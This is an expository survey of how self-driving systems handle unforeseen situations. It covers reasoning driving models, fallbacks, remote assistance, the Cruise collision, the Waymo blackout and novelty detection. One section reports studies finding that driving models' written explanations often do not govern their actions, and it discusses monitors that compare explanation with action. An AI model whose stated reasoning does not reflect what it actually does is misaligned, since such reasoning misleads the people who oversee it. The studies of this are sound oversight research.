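Writing down everyday knowledge one entry at a time would be very laborious, so many developers now try to obtain it from large neural networks trained on text and images. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one for driving.

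The model receives images from several cameras at several recent moments, along with the car's recent motion. It can also take text, such as a navigation instruction. It then generates a short explanation that links something visible to a driving decision, such as that the car should move right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane.

NVIDIA trained the model on recorded moments when the vehicle made a clear driving decision. For each moment, human or automatic labellers chose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list. They could describe the causes more freely, but could use only what was visible before the decision.

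The list of steering decisions includes briefly crossing a lane line to get around a blockage, which suits a fallen load. None of the speed decisions clearly covers stopping for an object in the lane. The model may brake for a load anyway, because it learns from recorded paths as well as labels, but its training still relies on people listing the possible decisions beforehand.

The explanation is one of the inputs for planning the path. A decoder produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. A formula for vehicle motion then converts them into positions over about six seconds, which rules out impossible movements such as sliding directly sideways. NVIDIA trains the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it when the path matches the explanation, but this does not guarantee that they match.

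In NVIDIA's road tests, the model took 99 milliseconds to respond. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, considers verbose reasoning too slow for real-time driving. If a model wrote for two seconds before acting, a car at the same speed would already have reached a load 50 m ahead.

### Results on rare situations

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's planned path with the path the vehicle took in a recorded scene, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car in simulation or on the road, so an early mistake changes what follows.

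NVIDIA compared *Alpamayo-R1* with a model that produced only a path. *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12% more accurately on challenging cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had close encounters 25% less often. NVIDIA also mentions Poutine, another model that generates written reasoning, which won a 2025 driving challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo.

These results suggest that training a model to explain its decisions can improve its driving. However, the Alpamayo-R1 figures come from its developer and are relative. A 35% reduction could mean that the car left the road 13 times instead of 20, or 130 times instead of 200.

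Rare situations also differ from unexpected ones. A model may handle roadworks better because people labelled the important details in its training data, but it may be no better at handling an object that nobody thought to label.

The improvement does not prove that the model acts on its explanations either, because learning to write them might have made the network better at noticing important parts of an image. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. When people evaluated an existing driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths. Gammelli and Pavone then trained a planner for faithfulness. It scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained with the best existing alignment method and 18% higher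 than one trained to reduce path errors, and its driving remained competitive.

### Whether the stated reason governs the path

Researchers can test faithfulness directly by changing a model's explanation but not the camera images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For example, they might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and then let the model plan a path from the altered text.

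They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, because any change of words can shift the path a little. They also blanked the cameras for a large change to compare against. The table shows the results for three models on 349 recorded driving events. The two middle columns give the average shift in the path as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras.

| Model | Deleting the explanation | Rewriting its decision | Path ended on the stated side |
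|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's path usually went in the direction given in its explanation, but deleting the explanation affected the path more than changing its meaning did. The explanation and the path may both follow from the images, in which case they can agree even if the explanation has little influence on the path. A passenger would probably find the explanations convincing.

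The explanations affected the Alpamayo models' paths somewhat more, but their paths ended on the stated side only about half the time, as expected by chance. This test may be unfair to them. NVIDIA's list of decisions includes small, temporary moves around an obstacle before the car returns to its position in the lane. The end of the path would not reveal such a move, and on a bend it would mostly reflect the shape of the road. The Alpamayo-R1 version in this test had also not received the reinforcement learning that, according to NVIDIA, improves consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

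Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so the models were not repeating stock phrases. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

Other tests gave conflicting results on whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or strong acceleration. The paths stayed almost identical whenever the model had images or the car's recent motion, and the reasons had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a driving-simulator study which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not.

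This disagreement may come partly from the different methods. VLADriveBench checked whether stated speed changes matched actual ones, and explanations might influence speed more than steering. For now, an accident investigator should not assume that a car's written explanation gives the cause of its action.

### Pooling beliefs between machines

A car that has just passed the load may have had a much better view of it than the car 50 m away. If the cars can exchange messages, the second car can use the first one's belief, but it needs a rule for handling conflicting reports. Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, points out that a majority vote gives poorly placed machines the same weight as well-placed ones. Relying only on the best-placed machine avoids this, but the whole group will then copy any mistake that machine makes.

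In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) rank machines by qualities such as viewing angle and distance. One machine outranks another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Under their two-expert rule, a machine changes its belief only if two higher-ranked machines contradict it.

In their example, five cars are at a junction with a pedestrian on the crossing. Three detect the pedestrian. The other two register the crossing as free, and one of them has a camera image that does not show the pedestrian. The rule corrects both. A majority vote would also have given the right answer here, by three to two.

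The rules differed much more in a simulation with 20 machines and 100 sets of randomly generated beliefs, of which 52.7% were wrong at the start.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8% | 50% |
| Best-placed machine | 50.4% | 3% |
| Two experts | 50.8% | 2% |

It is unclear what these are percentages of, but they differ greatly. A majority vote was bound to do badly when most beliefs were wrong. The simulation also favoured the expert rules, because Saidi and colleagues assumed that machines with better sensors and positions made fewer errors. In a group where every machine was fairly reliable, with error rates of at most 22%, the majority vote did better than the two-expert rule. In a group with error rates of 80% to 95%, every rule introduced more errors than it corrected.

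Pooling could help with an unfamiliar load if the shared statements are general enough. Saidi and colleagues give the example of cars sharing the statement "road segment X is blocked by pedestrian". For an unfamiliar load, designers would also have to let cars report that the road is blocked without naming the obstacle. It is harder for cars to share whether the load is light enough to drive over, unless designers have included a suitable statement. Cars with the same perception software could also make the same mistake, however good their positions. Because cars move, the ranking changes constantly, so Saidi and colleagues list fast updating among the open problems.

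### False explanations, untestable behaviour and unranked goals

Reasoning can make a wrong decision look well founded. A car might infer that the object ahead is flapping, that flapping objects are light, and that it can therefore drive on. If the object is a crate under a tarpaulin, the reasoning is valid but rests on a false premise. An engineer who read the explanation without seeing the crate might find nothing wrong with it.

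A machine that works out its own response is also hard to verify. In model checking, a standard method, a program explores every state in a description of the system and its surroundings. Vassev and Hinchey (2017) say in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* that this cannot work for unforeseen behaviour, though engineers can simulate some of it with randomly generated conditions.

The problem gets worse if the machine keeps learning. Vassev and Hinchey describe a spam filter whose user reads certain messages and then deletes them. The filter wrongly learns that the user doesn't want such messages and starts to block them. In the same way, a car that has met a hundred harmless bags might learn not to brake for low objects, and then hit a crate.

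Better reasoning would not settle which goal should come first. Suppose the car cannot wait for the motorcycle to pass. It estimates a 30% chance that the load is solid, and its designers rate the harm of hitting a solid load at 10 units, so staying in lane has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The car also estimates a 5% chance that swerving will injure the motorcyclist. If the designers rate that injury at 50 units, swerving has an expected harm of 2.5 and the car swerves. If they rate it at 70, the expected harm is 3.5 and the car stays in its lane.

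Someone therefore has to choose between 50 and 70, or use a different method of comparison. *Autonomics* suggests weights, priorities and constraints, or negotiation between the software components responsible for different goals. It also notes that courts often debate at length whether one human decision in one situation was right. Designers would need a ranking that works in situations they have never considered.

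### Reasoning that proposes and a layer that decides

Supporters can answer many of these objections by combining reasoning with a verified safety layer. The reasoning system proposes actions, and the safety layer switches to its backup whenever a proposal is unsafe or late. Vassev and Hinchey similarly recommend that a machine not be allowed to weaken properties such as safety as it adapts, unless a person changes the permitted range.

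Engineers can also limit reasoning and learned components to the jobs where they are most useful. *Autonomics* suggests that a neural network could read speed-limit signs while a conventional program makes sure the car obeys them. A conventional program might also keep the car in a well-marked lane, and a learned component might take over when sand covers the road. Some component then has to judge whether the road is clean or sandy, and a wrong judgment would leave the less suitable program in control.

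Another possible safeguard is to compare the explanation with the path before the car moves. *Drive the Thoughts* examines this kind of check and describes it as difficult in practice, because an explanation may refer to the scene, as in "pass to the left of the truck", while the path is only a series of positions. To compare them, the monitor has to know where the truck is, so it depends on perception too. Even a perfect match would not show that the explanation is true.

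The combination works best when a safe fallback is available. In the car park, reasoning might lead the robot to notice the child and call for help, while the layer prevents a collision if the reasoning goes wrong. On the motorway, the layer has no safe action to substitute when the load appears 50 m ahead. It can either brake, which still results in a crash, or allow a manoeuvre that it cannot prove safe. The choice depends on the system's beliefs about the load and the motorcycle, which the layer cannot check.

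## The view that the machine should stop or ask a person

A machine does not have to identify something unexpected if it can stop safely or if a person can identify it instead. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for an empty bag and waits until a person tells it to proceed. Its developers did not have to foresee the bag or build a machine that could identify it.

Supporters of this view can point out that a few responses cover a wide range of surprises. Developers can test three or four ways of stopping far more thoroughly than they can test responses to everything that might lie on a road. People are also still good at making sense of odd scenes. But stopping can be dangerous, and people take time to answer.

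### Forms of fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it can't continue its task normally. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company largely owned by General Motors, sent California's utilities regulator two investigation reports that include its list of fallbacks. The list ranks five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car has lost.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
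|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as junctions |
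| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The fallbacks that are best for other traffic require the most from the car. To pull over, it must find a free place and steer into it. Stopping in the lane requires much less, but on a motorway it may be the most dangerous choice.

All five states describe faults in the car, so none of them covers a car without faults that meets an unfamiliar load. Its designers therefore need further rules for when something outside the car calls for a fallback.

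The stable stop at the end is called the minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the name because the definition requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash, not minimize it. A car that stops just past a blind bend might therefore qualify. An amendment to the draft global rules for driverless vehicles, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a weaker term, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, notes that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach such a condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place.

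### Machines that cannot stop

An aeroplane in flight cannot stop the way a car can stop in its lane, because it needs forward speed to stay up. If its engine fails at 3,000 m and it glides 15 m forward for every metre of height it loses, it can travel 45 km and must then land on whatever is there. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down.

Some small aircraft have emergency automatic landing as a substitute. A passenger can turn on Garmin's Autoland, for example, by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, and the system also turns on automatically when the pilot stops responding. The software picks an airport based on distance, runway length, weather and fuel. It flies there, broadcasts the plan by radio, lands and brakes to a stop.

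The pilot's collapse is unexpected, but the task that follows is fixed. The only goal is to land safely, a database holds the runways and terrain, and air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away. Engineers can therefore test the landing many times in advance, and the software does not have to diagnose the pilot. It is designed for an aircraft that still flies normally. Pulling a car over in a city has a similar goal, but nobody clears the road, and there may be cyclists in the stopping place.

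### The handover demand in UN Regulation 157

If a driver is on board, the car can ask the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how this must work for automated lane keeping, in which the car does all the driving within its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited such systems to 60 km/h. The newer version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty list.

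When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, and the car's own screens must immediately stop showing anything unrelated to driving, such as a film. If the driver does not take over, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre and stops, for example on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane.

Some demands for the driver to take over come from planned events, such as a motorway exit. Others come from events that the regulation describes as "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, missing lane markings and "load falling from truck". The car may therefore ask its driver to deal with a falling load.

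The machine can ask a person only if there is time for the person to think, so it must handle more urgent surprises itself. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². With the usual delay of 0.5 s, a car travelling at 30 m/s faces such a risk if it detects a load less than about 105 m away. The system must then respond by itself, by braking or, if it has suitable sensors, by swerving across a lane marking. Giving the driver several seconds of notice would not help with a load 50 m ahead.

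The regulation reduces urgent surprises by tying speed to sensor range. At every speed it operates at, the system must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane. It must also minimise the risk from obstacles that appear suddenly, but the drafters accept that it may not always succeed.

Even the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop depends on assumptions about other traffic. Suppose that a car has slowed to 60 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h and must move into a slower lane. Its rear sensors detect nothing. The regulation requires it to assume that a vehicle is approaching at 160 km/h from the very edge of the sensors' range. That vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the lane change begins, and should end up no closer than the car travels in half a second. The sensors must therefore reach

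27.8 × 0.4 + 27.8²/(2 × 3.7) + 16.7 × 0.5 ≈ 124 m

behind the car, where 27.8 m/s is the difference in speed and 16.7 m/s is the car's own speed. For a move onto the hard shoulder, the assumed speed is only 80 km/h, and the same calculation gives about 15 m. A car with poor rear sensors might be able to reach the hard shoulder but not the slow lane, even though both look empty.

### How remote assistance works

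A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so its operator employs people to help remotely. In remote assistance, these people advise the car but do not drive it. The car usually requests the help. For instance, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes cars that sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" at a traffic signal that has gone dark. To ask, the car must detect that it needs help, which is itself difficult.

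The operator then needs enough information to judge the scene. In the Cruise collision described below, the car sent a three-second video of the impact within seconds, and remote staff also received live pictures and sound. The staff were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away by Koopman's estimate.

The person's answer settles only part of the decision. If the person says "Treat this junction as a four-way stop", the car must still use its own sensors to choose when to go, how fast and along what path. Such advice is also less affected by delay than "go now", because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 m if ten seconds pass between the picture and the answer.

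If a remote operator answers late or the connection fails, the car can wait, try again or use a fallback that needs no outside help. Remote assistance can shorten a stop or make it unnecessary, but a fully autonomous car must still be able to stop safely by itself when it has no signal, such as in a tunnel.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board crossed a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had entered the crossing ahead against a red signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her. They come from Koopman's reconstruction and from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise filed with the regulator.

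| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m before the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a brief stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
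| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m |

The car's software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact, which it estimated from the last position at which it had tracked the object. Just before the collision, its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classed the collision as a side impact, less severe than a frontal one, and selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

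The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not treat the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward. If the car had located either the impact or the lane correctly, it would probably have stayed where it was.

Pulling over was therefore a valid decision but an unsound one. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the collision. In ISO 21448's terms, the intended function was insufficient. The car's left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

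The car stopped dragging the pedestrian partly by luck. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software entered a degraded state meant for malfunctions, which stopped the car. Without this, according to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The car had no malfunction, but its software had misinterpreted what had happened.

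Opinions differ about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by requesting full braking 0.78 s before impact, but judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs, since the car had tracked both her and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. There is little disagreement about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

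Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, and that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the obstruction to traffic. The Cruise car's wait could have been very short, because its remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. UN Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to alert its driver after a collision that a careful human would notice, but the Cruise car had no driver and did not wait for its remote staff.

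It is less certain that the staff would have used the time well. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Yet the remote centre described the event as a minor collision, and Koopman found no sign that it called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, could not interview those two operators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports Cruise filed present events as favourably as possible.

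Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department said the company had failed to disclose the second movement.

Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in the street and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. Such criticism gives a company a reason to make its cars clear the lane fast.

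### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) mentions videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

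Waymo had programmed these cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, so a single dark signal was not an unexpected situation. In some cases, however, a car would first ask a person to confirm its choice. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

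As the outage went on, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

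The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence about the whole system, because Waymo gives no figures for requests, stopped cars or waiting times. If one car got stuck for every hundred crossings, there would have been 70 obstructions in a city where the police were already directing traffic.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights. City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to the local news site Hoodline (2025). Both may be right, since a few stalled cars do far more harm at a junction that is already jammed.

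A general instruction to be more cautious would not have corrected both errors, because the car in the Cruise collision moved when it should have waited, while cars during the outage waited when moving on would often have been better. Waiting does little harm after a collision with a person but can do great harm at a dark junction with a fire engine behind, so the car has to identify the kind of situation it is in before it can choose the right fallback.

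### How many people a fleet needs

A calculation shows how a backlog can form so quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each asks for help once an hour, and an answer takes one minute. The requests add up to 1,000 minutes of work per hour, which keeps about 17 people busy on average (1,000/60).

The company needs a few more than 17 people, because requests do not arrive evenly. With 25 people, only about 4% of requests would have to wait, if requests arrive at random and answer times vary as standard queueing models assume. That reserve would be comfortable on an ordinary day.

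Then a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour. Answering without delay would keep about 170 people busy, but only 25 are on duty. They can answer 25 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. In that time, a car drives for about 5 minutes, waits 34 minutes for a free person and spends 1 minute getting its answer. At any moment, about 850 cars are in the queue and only 125 are driving.

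These numbers are invented, and Waymo's staffing and request rates may be quite different, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures. A small reserve of people can serve a large fleet because the cars usually need help at different times. When a surprise affects all the cars at once, that reserve is no longer enough. Human drivers also slow down at dark junctions, but they don't have to wait for remote help because each car has its own driver.

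Stopped cars can also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some robotaxis in San Francisco. Staff may then have to release particular cars before others can move. If the system treats every car as a separate case, a person may spend a minute helping a car that another car is still blocking.

### Making the human reserve go further

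Operators can reduce the number of requests. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send nearly the same request, so one person could answer for a whole district. Waymo's update works roughly like this, since it gives the cars information about the outage so that each one doesn't have to request help. If it brought requests back to one an hour in the example, 25 people would again be enough. But fewer people would then check individual junctions, and a police officer may be waving traffic through one of them. The update also addresses only power cuts, and the next unexpected event that affects many cars at once may be something else.

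A company could also pool staff across cities. Suppose ten cities have 1,000 cars each. If every city kept enough people for its own power cut, the company would need about 1,670 people. If a power cut hits only one city at a time, a shared centre needs about 170 people for that city and 150 for the other nine, or 320 in all. This works as long as the surprises are local, but a faulty software update or a failure at the assistance centre would affect all ten cities at once.

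An operator can also withdraw its cars, as Waymo eventually did, before the queue grows. The cars must then find parking places without asking anyone. A car stuck in a jammed junction probably can't, so the operator must decide to withdraw while traffic is still moving.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too soon. A person on board could have prevented the dragging and many of the earlier strandings, and with one in every car, a company would not run short of people to help during a power cut. But keeping a person in every car removes much of a robotaxi company's reason for building driverless cars.

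In a Reuters report, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman and another specialist, Cummings, propose that operators whose fleets pass a certain size should need additional permits and have to show that they can deal with large-scale failures. Koopman called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said that an earthquake would have been a problem. An earthquake might also bring down the mobile phone network just as every car asked for help. Each car would then have only its own fallback, and a thousand cars stopped safely in their lanes could still block ambulances.

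## Whether a system can tell that its assumptions have failed

A car can stop or ask for help only if it detects that something is wrong, and the other three approaches depend on a similar signal. If designers made the decisions in advance, the car must detect when it is outside the conditions they planned for. A safety layer must detect when the road is too slippery for its braking assumption. A machine that reasons must detect when its general patterns do not apply.

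Novelty detection refers to methods a system uses to assess whether its current input or situation is outside what it was built or trained for. These methods may have to detect quite different problems. Low sun can turn a camera image almost white, which is unusual sensor data. A lorry carrying traffic lights puts familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. A road can look normal but be covered in ice, which breaks a design assumption. A method that detects one of these problems may miss the others.

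### Unusual sensor data

Most research on novelty detection concerns neural networks that classify images. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most methods are designed to detect new content, such as an animal that isn't in any training image. Fewer are designed to detect familiar content that looks different, for example because of heavy rain.

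The simplest methods use the network's outputs. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each category it was trained to recognize and picks the category with the highest logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a wider gap between it and the rest. For example, a network might give an ordinary car logits of 9 for "car", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "sign", but give a fallen load 4, 3 and 3. The standard formula converts these logits into a confidence in "car" of 99.9% for the car and 58% for the load. A detector that flags anything below 90% would flag the load.

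However, networks are often confident about kinds of objects that were not in their training data. If the load is a crate with the outline of a small car, the network may give it a logit of 9 for "car" as well.

Other methods use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before the logits, and measure how far they are from those of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that both kinds of score measure whether the network responds unusually, not whether the input is new. A network trained only to tell cars from pedestrians may have learned to use height and width and ignore texture. A hay bale the size of a car would then have ordinary features. Conversely, a pedestrian in deep shadow may get a low confidence even though the training data contained thousands of pedestrians. The paper argues that some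 of these errors cannot be eliminated, because a network trained only on familiar data usually cannot learn which features would distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer for images like those in the data, but constrains them much less on other images. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a load is solid. If all five give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If they give 5%, 95%, 20%, 90% and 40%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The networks can still all make the same mistake, because they learned from the same images.

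### What conformal prediction guarantees

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this threshold so that the rate of false alarms has a known limit.

Suppose engineers run a detector on 999 ordinary situations that they did not use for training, and set the alarm threshold at the 950th smallest score. If a new ordinary situation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top 50 places, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

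This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, which is useful because nobody can fully analyse a large network. For the same reason, it doesn't limit how many novel situations the detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would miss 95% of novel situations.

The ranking argument fails if future situations do not resemble the 999 situations. If engineers collected those in summer, ordinary winter scenes might score much higher, and half might trigger alarms. Engineers can recalibrate the detector only after they collect winter data. The 5% is also an average over all ordinary driving. If tunnels make up 1% of that driving, the detector could raise an alarm in every tunnel and still satisfy the guarantee.

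### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) define a semantic anomaly as a scene in which individually common objects stand in an unexpected relationship. Their examples include a stop sign on a billboard and a full moon that looks like a traffic light. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that such scenes are especially hard for models trained mainly on routine data. A detector that checks each object separately may miss the anomaly.

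Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and are trained on far more than driving data. Brusnicki and colleagues first asked 32 of these models whether real driving images were anomalous. GPT-5 detected 77% of the anomalies, but several others detected fewer than half. The researchers then had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before it classified the whole scene. This raised the share of anomalies that Gemini 2.0 Flash detected from 62% to 90%. The team used labels produced this way, many of them corrected by people, to train a much smaller model that could run in a car.

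An unusual scene does not always require a car to change what it is doing. It should stop for a fire hose lying across its lane but drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that checks the car's action together with the scene. A model takes 2.5 seconds of video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and the monitor compares this prediction with what the car did.

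| Method | Test material | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one question | Real images | 62% | 16% | 3 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step descriptions | Real images | 90% | 14% | 18 s |
| Small trained model | Real images | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |
| Monitor that compares action with scene | Generated video | 77% | 12% | 47 s |

The false-alarm rates for the real images were calculated from the published accuracy and the share of anomalies caught. The 47-second figure comes from a variant of the monitor that used a decision time marked by hand for each clip.

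The small model did well on test images from the same collection as its training images, but it may do worse on arrangements unlike any in that collection. When Adejumo and colleagues trained their model on some versions of a scenario and tested it on others, it was right 94% of the time. On kinds of scenarios absent from training, its accuracy fell to 74%, below the 82% it reached without this extra training.

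In the variant with hand-marked times, the action monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard. Failing to react is more likely to hurt someone. All the footage was artificial, and the monitor analysed it afterwards without controlling a car.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests a faster method on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. A language model lists types of danger in advance, such as "worker injury". A second model then measures how close a description of the scene is in meaning to each danger. The threshold for treating a scene as dangerous is set by conformal prediction on descriptions of safe scenes. The robot treats a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as dangerous, although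 a person alone is also harmless.

The method caught 82% of the robot's unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones when it used the best of three models for measuring closeness. Another model caught 97% of the dangers in a synthetic boating test but only 59% in the robot data. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the best detector in one setting will be best in another.

### Broken design assumptions

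An assumption can fail even when nothing in the scene looks odd. *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024) describes hazards that arise without any fault, because an assumption about the surroundings is no longer true. Monitors that check only the system's requirements miss these hazards. For example, a car that keeps the 83 m gap calculated for a dry road still meets its distance requirement on ice, where that gap is too short.

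Aniculăesei proposes that engineers write down each assumption during design and build a separate monitor for it. On the icy road, the distance monitor would detect no problem, but the assumption monitor would report that the car can no longer brake at 4 m/s², so the warning could come before the car breaks any requirement. She tried the approach on a service robot in a hospital ward and on a function that estimates a car's speed, for which one monitor checked the error in the satellite positioning data.

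A monitor can check an assumption only if the machine can observe whether the assumption holds. A car can compare the deceleration it commands with the deceleration it gets, but only while it is braking. At a steady speed on a straight road, it gets little evidence about grip. The safe-distance formula also assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A monitor can detect that this is false only when the car ahead is already braking harder.

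To monitor an assumption, engineers also have to know they have made it. In the earlier flooded underpass example, they could monitor the rain limit, but not the assumption that deep water comes only from rain, because nobody had written it down. Monitors for explicit assumptions are still useful, because they can be precise and an engineer can see why one raised an alarm.

### Why detection cannot be learned in general

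Better detectors will avoid some of these errors, but there are mathematical limits to what any detector can learn from ordinary data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues study an algorithm that is trained only on ordinary examples and then tested on a mixture of ordinary and novel ones. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows. This must hold for every combination of ordinary and novel data in a stated set. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, detection is not learnable when the set includes all combinations.

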